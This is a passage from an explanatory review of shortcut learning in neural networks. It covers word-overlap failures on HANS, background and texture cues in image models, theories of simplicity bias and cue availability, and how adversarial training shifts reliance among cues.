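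*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models rely on word overlap, a cue that does not depend on any particular word. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In MultiNLI, a standard training set, the second sentence usually follows if all its words appear in the first: 2,158 pairs fit this rule and 261 contradict it. The rule fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

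Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 such pairs, and the second sentence follows from the first in half of them. They tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI. The models were nearly always right when the second sentence followed, but in most cases they were right less than 10% of the time when it did not. BERT scored 0% on pairs that just swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

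Scores this far below chance show systematic errors, because a model that guessed would be right about half the time. People recruited online also found HANS difficult and were right 76% of the time, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT probably had the information it needed. Earlier work had found that it could match verbs to their subjects, which requires some information about who is doing what. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute the failure largely to the training data, which did little to train BERT to use this information for inference. Similarly, researchers have recovered shape information from texture-biased image networks.

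Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data solved most of the problem for the models that could represent word order. But when the added data left out some sentence types, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose conclusions did follow. The data still contained many passives whose conclusions did not follow, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut, which was to answer "no" to every passive.

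### How researchers find these cues, and what they can miss

Controlled swaps give the most direct evidence that a model uses a particular cue, but researchers must first suspect the cue and be able to isolate it. Both are easier with a meadow in the background than with the way a hospital processes its X-rays. Swaps can also introduce new cues. In some ImageNet-9 images, a filled rectangle hides the object, and the rectangle's size is a clue to what the object was. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on background-only images, compared with 11% for guessing.

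Another method is to show a model only the suspected cue. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly. Backgrounds are therefore informative, but a network trained on whole pictures may use them less. A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training classified only 17.8% of backgrounds correctly.

Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer, so they can reveal unsuspected cues. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each one pointed to a particular hospital. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions each identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The cue could have been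 spread across the whole image, as the effects of compression are, but a heat map does not show which property of a region matters. These maps also came from the network trained to recognise hospitals, so they do not show what the pneumonia network used.

Researchers can test a model at a new hospital without guessing which cue it relies on, but a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cause. The patients may differ, or doctors may label X-rays differently. The same shortcut can also work at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

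Even data from a single hospital can contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

Scores for separate groups have a similar limit, because they depend on which examples represent each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the rare group of the Waterbirds dataset. Most of the training methods it compared were then notably less accurate on their worst group, although the broad categories of bird and background had not changed.

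### Which failures remain in newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that backgrounds still mislead many kinds of image model, but that word overlap misleads large language models much less than it used to.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 image models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted in objects from other classes. Instead of sorting backgrounds into matching and mismatching ones, they measured the distance between the pasted object's class and the class of the original photograph:

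distance = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists of weights that a trained classifier uses to recognise the two classes. The distance is small for classes that a classifier treats as similar, such as two kinds of bird. The researchers averaged it over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale.

Every model became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest pairs and the most distant. Pasting alone cannot explain this, because every image in the comparison contains a pasted object. CLIP followed the same trend, so learning from captions did not remove the dependence on backgrounds. These figures are not directly comparable with those from ImageNet-9, which has nine classes instead of 1,000.

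The models still relied mainly on the object. Their accuracy was only about 12 to 16 percentage points lower on plain backgrounds than on the original photographs. When six representative models were shown only the background, they named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, but far below their usual accuracy.

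The pattern has exceptions. Some backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings than of nature, made unrelated objects easier to recognise. The steady decline also did not appear when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the meanings of the class names. The effect seems to depend on whether classifiers treat two classes as visually similar, which is not always the same as whether people would expect to see them together.

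In one vision transformer, the researchers could examine what each small patch of the image contributed to the answer. In some errors, many patches supported the right object but the final answer was wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the possible answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, measured on the same images the researchers had analysed. However, in most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds, few patches supported the right object, so a better way of combining the patches would solve only part of the problem.

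Vision-language models built on CLIP could inherit this weakness, although the effect may be larger or smaller in models that can describe a scene freely.

For text, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on HANS without giving it any example answers. It scored 82%, above the 76% that McCoy and colleagues reported for people recruited online but below the 97% for linguists. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 75% in an earlier test, and BERT models trained on MultiNLI score between 52% and 57%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its score probably understates current models' ability. HANS has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen similar examples during training.

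Older models still fail in this way. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, trained BERT in the usual way and tested it on HANS. On pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT's accuracy ranged from 1.4% to 9.5%, depending on the type of pair. The improvement therefore came from changes in the models and in how people train and use them.

A higher score on HANS does not always mean better reasoning. When Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a structured description of each sentence's meaning, its score on HANS rose from 82% to 87%, but its score on MultiNLI fell from 91% to 75%. The descriptions exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model more likely to answer that the second sentence did not follow from the first. This bias raised the HANS score because HANS tests for the opposite mistake, answering that the second sentence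 follows when it does not.

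## Why does training settle on one predictive cue and not another?

Grass, hospital marks and the word "not" all help to predict labels, but in some experiments, networks given two reliable cues used one and completely ignored the other. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that classifiers tend to use any predictive signal, which, taken literally, means that these networks would have used both. If the different kinds of shortcut have a single cause, that cause has to explain which of several predictive cues a network ends up using.

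### An ignored half of the image

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck.

Either half is nearly enough to solve the task. A network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time. But four standard image networks trained on the stacked images relied entirely on the digits. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random ones, the networks gave the same answers with essentially the same confidence. Their answers became unrelated to the label when the digits were replaced. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the experiment and found accuracies of 99.85% with random photographs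 and 48.05% with random digits.

Shah and colleagues attribute the choice of cue to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple predictive rules even when more complex ones predict as well or better. They measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes. When the cue is a single number, each piece is a threshold. If one class always has high values and the other low values, one threshold separates them. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the number line, separating them takes six.

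A second experiment rules out the possibility that the networks chose the digits because the digits were slightly more reliable than the photographs. Shah and colleagues built artificial data with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and many seven-band cues that were always right. Networks trained on these data scored about 95% on new examples, and about 50% when the researchers randomised the simple cue. When trained without the simple cue, the same kinds of network learned the seven-band cues and scored 100%. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. The networks trained with the simple cue scored over 98% on their training examples, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions to it.

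The loss function helps explain why a network stops at one cue. A common loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, or how strongly the network favours the correct answer. Each example's influence on the weight updates is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) but only 0.007 when m = 5. If each training image pairs a digit with a car or truck, and the digits already give every image a large margin, learning to tell cars from trucks can hardly lower the loss any further.

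### Blocking the preferred cue

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) investigates whether networks can learn to use the photographs. Yunis first trained a small fully connected network on the stacked images in the ordinary way. When he then swapped the digits, so that a zero appeared above a truck, the network got nearly every image wrong. Swapping the photographs instead made no difference. This confirms the original result that, under ordinary training, the network relies on the digits.

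Yunis then trained new networks in rounds. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a standard calculation ranks the directions in the input by how strongly the matrix responds to them. After each round, he recorded the top three directions for every matrix and prevented later networks from using them. The next few networks relied on increasingly fine detail in the digits. The networks started to rely on the photographs only in later rounds, when most of the useful detail in the digits was blocked. Swapping the photographs then caused errors on more than 60% of images.

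The photographs were therefore usable all along, but training used them only when easier cues were unavailable. Yunis also tested whether the networks' middle layers contained information about the photographs. A simple classifier trained on the middle layers of networks from early rounds could tell cars from trucks 65.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for later rounds and 50% for guessing. He warns that these figures are probably too high because the classifier was nearly as large as the networks. Middle layers can also pass on information from the input even if training hasn't built a feature for it.

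Methods that retrain only the last layer depend on the network having already learned cues that it does not use. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) suggests that this may not hold in extreme cases, because a network effectively "forgets" other features when simple ones are enough to fit the training set perfectly.

Blocking directions worked less well on a larger image classifier. A set of networks trained this way did about as well on a new task as a set that differed only in their random starting points (30.4% against 29.8%). Yunis suspects that the blocked networks rediscovered the same features in a rearranged form.

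### Predictivity and availability

Complexity is only one reason a cue might be hard to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

To vary these separately, they generated data from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the intended cue. For a label y of +1 or −1, each number varies around yμ with a variance of 1. Its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which rises with μ. The network does not receive the hidden numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

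x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each cue appears in the input. The ratio α_s/α_c is the relative availability of the shortcut. The researchers also made some cues less available by passing them through layers of a random network, which the trained network then had to undo.

Making a cue 64 times stronger adds no information about the label, so it would not change how much a statistically optimal classifier relies on it. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance. The subtraction is needed because even the optimal classifier relies somewhat on a predictive shortcut.

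When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If that cue was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input. Networks with only linear units were relatively unbiased.

A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gave a similar result. In a linear network, the learned function is equally sensitive to the strength of both cues. In a ReLU network, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

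a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a₁ and a₂ are the availabilities of the two cues. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of a and μ. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once it is 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as strong. A cue that is right only 60% of the time would have to be about five times as strong.

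The proof relies on several approximations, including the assumption that examples of the same class vary little. The difference between the cues also appears only in the ninth derivative, a very fine measure of sensitivity, so the formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for an intended cue that is always right. If a spurious cue agrees with the label with probability α, it dominates when

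β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and intended cues. At 95% agreement, a spurious cue needs to be only about 11% stronger. The study confirmed this pattern with a linear model, so a strong cue can dominate training even without the nonlinearity that Hermann and colleagues emphasise.

### Size matters more than the type of cue

In images, one simple form of availability is the number of pixels a cue covers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained networks on pictures that each contained two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They then tested the networks on new combinations that paired features from different classes. The networks classified these pictures by whichever feature covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the large and small features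 reversed the result. With size controlled, the networks showed no general bias toward shape, texture or colour.

The one-cause claim predicts this result, so the result is good evidence that different visible cues have a common cause. However, the pictures were very simple, and real textures and outlines rarely cover the same number of pixels.

Wolff and Wolff also revisited the original cue-conflict images, on which an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Removing the texture outside the object's outline raised this to 66.3%, and halving the object's size as well raised it to 87.7%. Shrinking an object reduces the area of its texture faster than the length of its outline. Wolff and Wolff changed only the test images, so their results show how a trained network weighs the two cues but not why it learned them.

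Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset and found that they relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied both properties together. They overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with ten artificial textures, one per class, and trained simple classifiers on seven fixed representations of the images, most of them from pretrained networks. They then tested the classifiers on photographs with the wrong texture. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the texture.

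| Strength of the overlay | Texture matched the label in 10% of training images (chance) | In 75% | In 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.3% | 18.9% | 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 24.9% | 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 4.9% | 29.3% | 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 5.6% | 34.3% | 90.3% |

Most answers followed the texture when it predicted the label perfectly, even if it was weak, but a strong texture had little effect when it did not predict the label.

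### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure the simplicity and predictivity of a rule in the same unit, the bit. Suppose that someone wants to send the labels of N images to a person who already has the images. One way is to send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. The total cost in bits is

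L(p) + N · E[−log₂ p(y | x)],

where L(p) is the length of the description of rule p, and the second term is the average cost of each label multiplied by the number of images. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

For example, suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong for 5% of images. If it predicts each label with 95% confidence, the average cost of a label is

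0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

Suppose that the intended rule takes 2,000 bits to describe but is never wrong, so the labels cost nothing extra.

| Training images | Total cost of the shortcut | Total cost of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,532 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 5,828 bits | 2,000 bits |

The intended rule takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves about 0.29 bits per image, so it gives a shorter total description after about 6,600 images. If the shortcut were wrong only 1% of the time, this would take about 23,500 images. If the shortcut were always right, as with the digits in the stacked images, the intended rule would never give a shorter total description.

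To apply the theory to a real network, the researchers estimated the length of each rule's description. They shuffled every cue except one, trained networks on increasing amounts of these data, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the networks had fully learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a particular kind of network can learn it from few examples.

They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than five. In one version, the digit's colour was an easy cue but less reliable than its shape. Networks used colour when the training set was small and shape when it was larger. In another version, a watermark along the edge of the image predicted the label better than the shape did, but there were many different watermarks to learn. As the training set grew, networks switched from the shape to the watermark.

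Across all the versions, the training-set sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The comparison is not circular, because the predictions for networks trained with several cues came from measurements of how quickly networks learned each cue alone.

The watermark result is a reason not to assume that more data will always fix a shortcut. It is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call the structural case, where the unintended cue carries information that the intended concept lacks.

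The theory is harder to apply to ordinary photographs because it compares rules that each use one cue, while real networks can combine many partly reliable ones. Even in these experiments, networks shifted from one cue to another gradually rather than all at once.

### The order in which networks learn cues

The compression account predicts which rule a network will have after training but does not describe how training produces it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this process step by step for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

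Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The other numbers are noise.

When training starts, the weights are tiny, and the gradient on each one depends mainly on how well its input agrees with the label on average. If λ is 0.1, the third number has an average agreement of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The first two have an average agreement of 0, because neither predicts the label without the other. The network therefore starts learning the shortcut at once, and its weight on it grows exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow, but they start far behind. The network soon becomes confident about most examples, which shrinks their contribution to the gradient and leaves little to drive the learning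 of XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that do not. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. In their simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, the network kept the shortcut but eventually learned XOR too, using separate groups of units for the two rules.

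A network can learn an XOR rule as a shortcut. In the stars-and-moons example, a fully connected network learned the location rule, which was an XOR of horizontal and vertical position. Whether a network learns a rule depends on the other rules available and the network's design, as well as the rule's complexity.

### When a strong shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a reliable shortcut can be better than an unreliable one for learning the intended rule, even though it leaves fewer exceptions to learn from. They trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. A run counted as a success if, at some recorded point in training, the network correctly labelled all 2,048 test sequences for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

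| Training examples where the shortcut was right | Successful runs, smallest one-layer network | Successful runs, largest two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang propose that the two-layer network first learns the shortcut so well that the examples it fits stop affecting the weights. They call this shortcut saturation. The remaining 10% of examples, the exceptions to the shortcut, then dominate training and push the network towards the intended rule. At the end of training, the exceptions had on average about 17 times as much influence on the two-layer network's weights as the other examples did. The one-layer network may be too small to learn a second rule.

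This evidence is correlational, and a second layer hurt rather than helped on one of the four main tasks. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 15 of the larger network's 21 successful runs at 90% later went back to relying mostly on the shortcut.

When the shortcut is right 50% of the time, it does not help predict the label, so the failures in the first row of the table come from the difficulty of the intended rule. In an easier version with smaller numbers, the larger network succeeded in every run on balanced data. The results in the table therefore do not mean that biased data are generally better.

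Both studies suggest that the number of exceptions to the shortcut matters. When there are very few, a network can settle on the shortcut and stop learning, but more exceptions leave errors that can lead it to the intended rule, if it has the capacity to learn it. A perfect shortcut has no exceptions, so ordinary training provides almost no signal for learning the intended rule. The compression account supports the same conclusion with a different argument.

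Park and colleagues asked whether the reliability of a cue early in training has a lasting effect. They trained whole networks on photographs with textures that matched the label either at chance or 75% of the time, then tested them on photographs with the wrong texture. Networks followed the texture in 6.8% of cases if it had matched at chance in training, and in 74.7% if it had matched 75% of the time. When the texture predicted the label perfectly, networks followed it 98.1% of the time, even if the images were blurred or otherwise degraded.

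At least in these networks, early training without the shortcut only briefly delayed reliance on it. The networks that had started with an uninformative texture followed the texture 82.7% of the time after one further pass through training data in which it was highly reliable. After 48 passes, they followed it every time.

### What "simple" would mean for an invisible pattern

These experiments used abstract numbers or cues that people can generally see. The relabelling experiments suggest that imperceptible features also predict labels, but it is less clear that such features are simple or available, and a fine pattern spread over thousands of pixels does not look simple.

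Some evidence suggests that networks tend to rely on coarser cues. In Yunis's experiment, they used the overall form of the digits before fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied tasks in which texture is the intended cue. It found that networks learned from a few low-frequency components, which capture gradual changes in brightness across the image, even though the high-frequency components, which capture fine detail, predicted the label better.

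However, a pattern can look complicated and still be simple for a network. Suppose that pictures of cats contain a faint chessboard pattern of lighter and darker pixels, and that pictures of dogs contain the reverse pattern. A network can tell them apart by adding up the pixels with alternating weights of +1 and −1 and applying one threshold. By Shah and colleagues' measure, this is as simple as a cue can be. The outline of a cat is much more complicated, because the cat can appear in any position and pose. This fits the earlier finding that networks rely heavily on planted patterns that a weighted sum of pixels can detect, even when the patterns are invisible.

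Availability could also favour a pattern spread across the whole image, since Hermann and colleagues count repeating a cue as a way to amplify it. Such a pattern can be faint at every point and still provide a strong signal overall. For example, changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 2 brightness levels moves the image as far, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, as changing a single number by 2 × √3,072, or about 111 levels.

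The patterns that occur naturally in photographs may be much weaker than this. In the earlier example, cue A was right 90% of the time, and cue B was always right but had values of only ±0.01. Ilyas and colleagues' model rescales every feature to the same variance, which makes B the better cue. A real network receives the cues without this rescaling, so at the start of training the average agreement with the label is 0.8 for A and 0.01 for B, and the pull towards A is 80 times as strong. The network would learn A first, and would then learn B only because A is wrong on 10% of the examples. On this account, networks use imperceptible features because the more obvious cues are not accurate enough, rather than because the imperceptible ones are easy to learn.

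Under the compression account, non-robust features could be either simple or complex. Goh found that useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 were sums of many patterns, each only slightly informative. Such a sum needs only one threshold, so it is simple by Shah and colleagues' measure. But a network may need many examples to learn thousands of small weights accurately, in which case the same feature would take many bits to encode.

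Shah and colleagues propose a different link between simplicity and adversarial examples, which does not depend on invisible cues. If a network combined 50 equally strong cues, an attacker would have to change many of them, and the total change would need to be about seven times (√50) as large as for a network that used only one. On the stacked images, they found a single small change that caused errors across many images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digits. The network was easier to attack because it ignored the photographs. This may explain some of the vulnerability of real networks, but it does not account for the relabelling experiments.

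Applying Marty and colleagues' method to images in which only imperceptible features predict the label could show whether those features are easy or hard to learn. If they are easy to learn, like the coloured digits, networks should depend on them most when training data are scarce. If they are hard to learn, like the watermarks, networks should depend on them more as the training set grows.

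## Does removing one kind of cue remove the others?

Which cues a network uses seems to depend on how well each one predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. If so, a network that loses one cue should rely on the next best one, as when Yunis blocked the detail in the digits and his networks used the photographs instead. Under the one-remedy claim, by contrast, a network trained not to use one kind of unintended cue should also rely less on the others. Researchers have tested this by training networks not to use one kind of cue and measuring how much they then depend on another.

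### More shape after adversarial training

The clearest evidence that one remedy can reduce reliance on more than one kind of cue comes from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks on these images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the ordinary networks chose the shape 24.56% of the time on average, and the adversarially trained ones 67.08%. Adversarial training is a remedy for reliance on invisible patterns and makes no reference to shape, but it also reduced texture bias.

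The researchers then took photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly, altered them, and measured how many each version still got right. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary network and the second for the adversarially trained one.

| Alteration | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces shuffled | 34.6%, 16.9% | 49.7%, 31.2% | 58.0%, 34.5% |
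| Repainted in a random style | 6.3%, 9.1% | 13.7%, 12.5% | 10.7%, 15.6% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 20.1%, 35.3% | 43.5%, 44.6% | 17.0%, 53.9% |
| Reduced to a silhouette | 7.7%, 9.3% | 10.2%, 24.1% | 4.0%, 22.3% |
| Common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog | 35.1%, 44.9% | 58.3%, 38.8% | 56.9%, 48.8% |

Shuffling destroys the overall shape, and it hurt the adversarially trained networks more than the ordinary ones. On images with little or no normal texture, the adversarially trained networks did better in eight of the nine comparisons. These results agree with the cue-conflict scores, and they avoid some of the objections to that test because no second object's texture competes with the shape. On common corruptions, however, only AlexNet improved, and GoogLeNet lost almost 20 percentage points.

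Adversarial training does not seem to have given the networks better shape detectors. Chen and colleagues examined individual units and found that adversarial training had shifted many from detecting objects to detecting simpler patterns, such as colours and textures. Few units strongly favoured either shape or texture. In AlexNet, the first-layer filters became smoother and blocked fine noise that the ordinary network let through.

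So the networks may show a shape bias mainly because less fine detail reaches their later layers. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they stored a network's numbers less precisely. Its measured shape bias rose while it got worse at recognising both shape and texture.

### More background after adversarial training

Backgrounds are a harder test of the claim that one remedy works for all these cues, because a background such as a meadow is not a fine detail. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five sets of images. Adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds overall, but the effect depended on which changes to the images the training allowed.

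Ten of the networks were trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, and the other ten against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. The table shows how many networks lost more accuracy than an ordinary network did when the background was misleading.

| Limit during training | ImageNet-9 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| On the total change | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
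| On the change to each pixel | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With a limit on the total change, the networks consistently depended more on backgrounds, and the effect usually grew with the limit. On ImageNet-9, one such ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when a misleading background replaced a matching one, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the networks were about as likely to depend less on backgrounds as more.

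Two of the other tests measured how much accuracy fell when the researchers added noise to the object or to its surroundings. For networks trained with a limit on the total change, the surroundings mattered more relative to the object as the limit rose. Networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel showed the same trend with ten classes but not with 1,000.

The remaining test used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 54.5% in the most extreme case among the ResNet-50s, so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. The equivalent ratio for images with common corruptions, which leave the usual background in place, hardly varied between networks.

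The contrast fits a greater reliance on backgrounds, although ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which could account for some of the loss.

### Why an attacker makes a second cue worth using

A calculation with two cues explains how adversarial training can increase reliance on the wrong one. Suppose that the intended cue x₁ and a spurious cue x₂ both equal the label y, which is +1 or −1, throughout the training data. A linear model computes

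w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers according to the sign. With weights (1, 0), it uses only the intended cue. With weights (½, ½), it uses both equally. The two models give the same output on every training example, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer either.

An attacker who changes the cues by δ₁ and δ₂ shifts the output by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂. If the limit is on the total change, so that √(δ₁² + δ₂²) can be at most ε, the largest possible shift is

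ε · √(w₁² + w₂²).

This equals ε for weights (1, 0). For weights (½, ½) it is only about 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the change between two cues. If the limit applies to each cue separately, the attacker can change both by the full ε, and the largest shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|),

which equals ε for both models. The table gives the outputs for an example with the label +1 and a limit of ε = 1.2.

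| | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1, correct | 1, correct |
| Worst attack, limit on the total change | −0.2, wrong | 0.15, correct |
| Worst attack, limit on each cue | −0.2, wrong | −0.2, wrong |
| No attack, but the spurious cue is reversed | 1, correct | 0, undecided |

Adversarial training with a limit on the total change would therefore produce the model that splits its weight between the cues. That model is harder to attack but fails when the spurious correlation no longer holds. Shah and colleagues rely on the same geometry when they estimate that a network using 50 equal cues would be about seven times harder to attack.

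Moayeri and colleagues derived the formula for any number of cues and several kinds of limit. They describe the result as a game. If the model used only the intended cue, the attacker would direct the whole attack at that cue, leaving the spurious one intact and therefore worth using.

When the attacker's change to each cue is limited separately, a spurious cue becomes attractive only if it has a larger scale. For example, suppose that x₂ equals 4y instead of y. Weights of (0, ¼) then give the same output as before on the training data, but the attacker can shift that output by only ε/4. A faint pattern, by contrast, is fragile because it needs a large weight. Neither calculation depends on which cue the designers intended.

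The number of classes may have mattered in the noise tests because it affects how similar the classes' backgrounds are. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that when there are 1,000 classes, many have similar backgrounds, so an attacker needs only a small change to make a background look like one from the wrong class. With ten very different classes, the attacker needs a larger change, and the background gives more protection.

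They also tested directly whether a spurious cue can protect a network. They tinted CIFAR-10 photographs, making most images in five classes redder and most in the other five greener, and trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the networks were on similarly tinted test images. This benefit was up to four times as large on attacked images as on unattacked ones. The tint added a quarter of the full brightness range to one colour channel, which was too much for a small attack to reverse.

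Tang and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations, and their example is faint edges, which an attacker can easily add. The two findings are compatible if small-scale spurious cues make a network easier to attack and large-scale ones make it harder.

The theory assumes that the intended and spurious cues occupy separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for an object and its background but less so for an object's shape and colour.

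### Noise, fog and contrast

Common corruptions also test whether a remedy for one weakness helps with another, because nobody chooses them to fool a particular network. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two forms of one phenomenon, and support this with a formula that relates the two.

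Suppose that a linear classifier makes errors on a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an image, where the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ. The nearest error to the original image is then at a distance of

d = σ · z,

where z is the number of standard deviations above average that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, z is about 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of about 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. Even rare errors in noise therefore imply that an attacker can find one very close by.

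Neural networks are not linear, but when the researchers measured both quantities in several of them, most images fell close to the predicted relationship. One failure can therefore be estimated from the other, which links the two more closely than a shared description would.

The formula would lead us to expect adversarial training to help with noise, and it does. But Ford and colleagues found that it made other corruptions much more harmful. With the most severe reduction in contrast, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. In the densest artificial fog, the figures were 76.6% and 44.2%.

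Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, asked how the corruptions that adversarial training helps with differ from those it makes worse. They also tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on a variety of image transformations. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because those also appear in the test. The table gives average accuracy over five levels of severity. Their ordinary network was not the one Ford and colleagues used, so its scores differ.

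| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (random speckling) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
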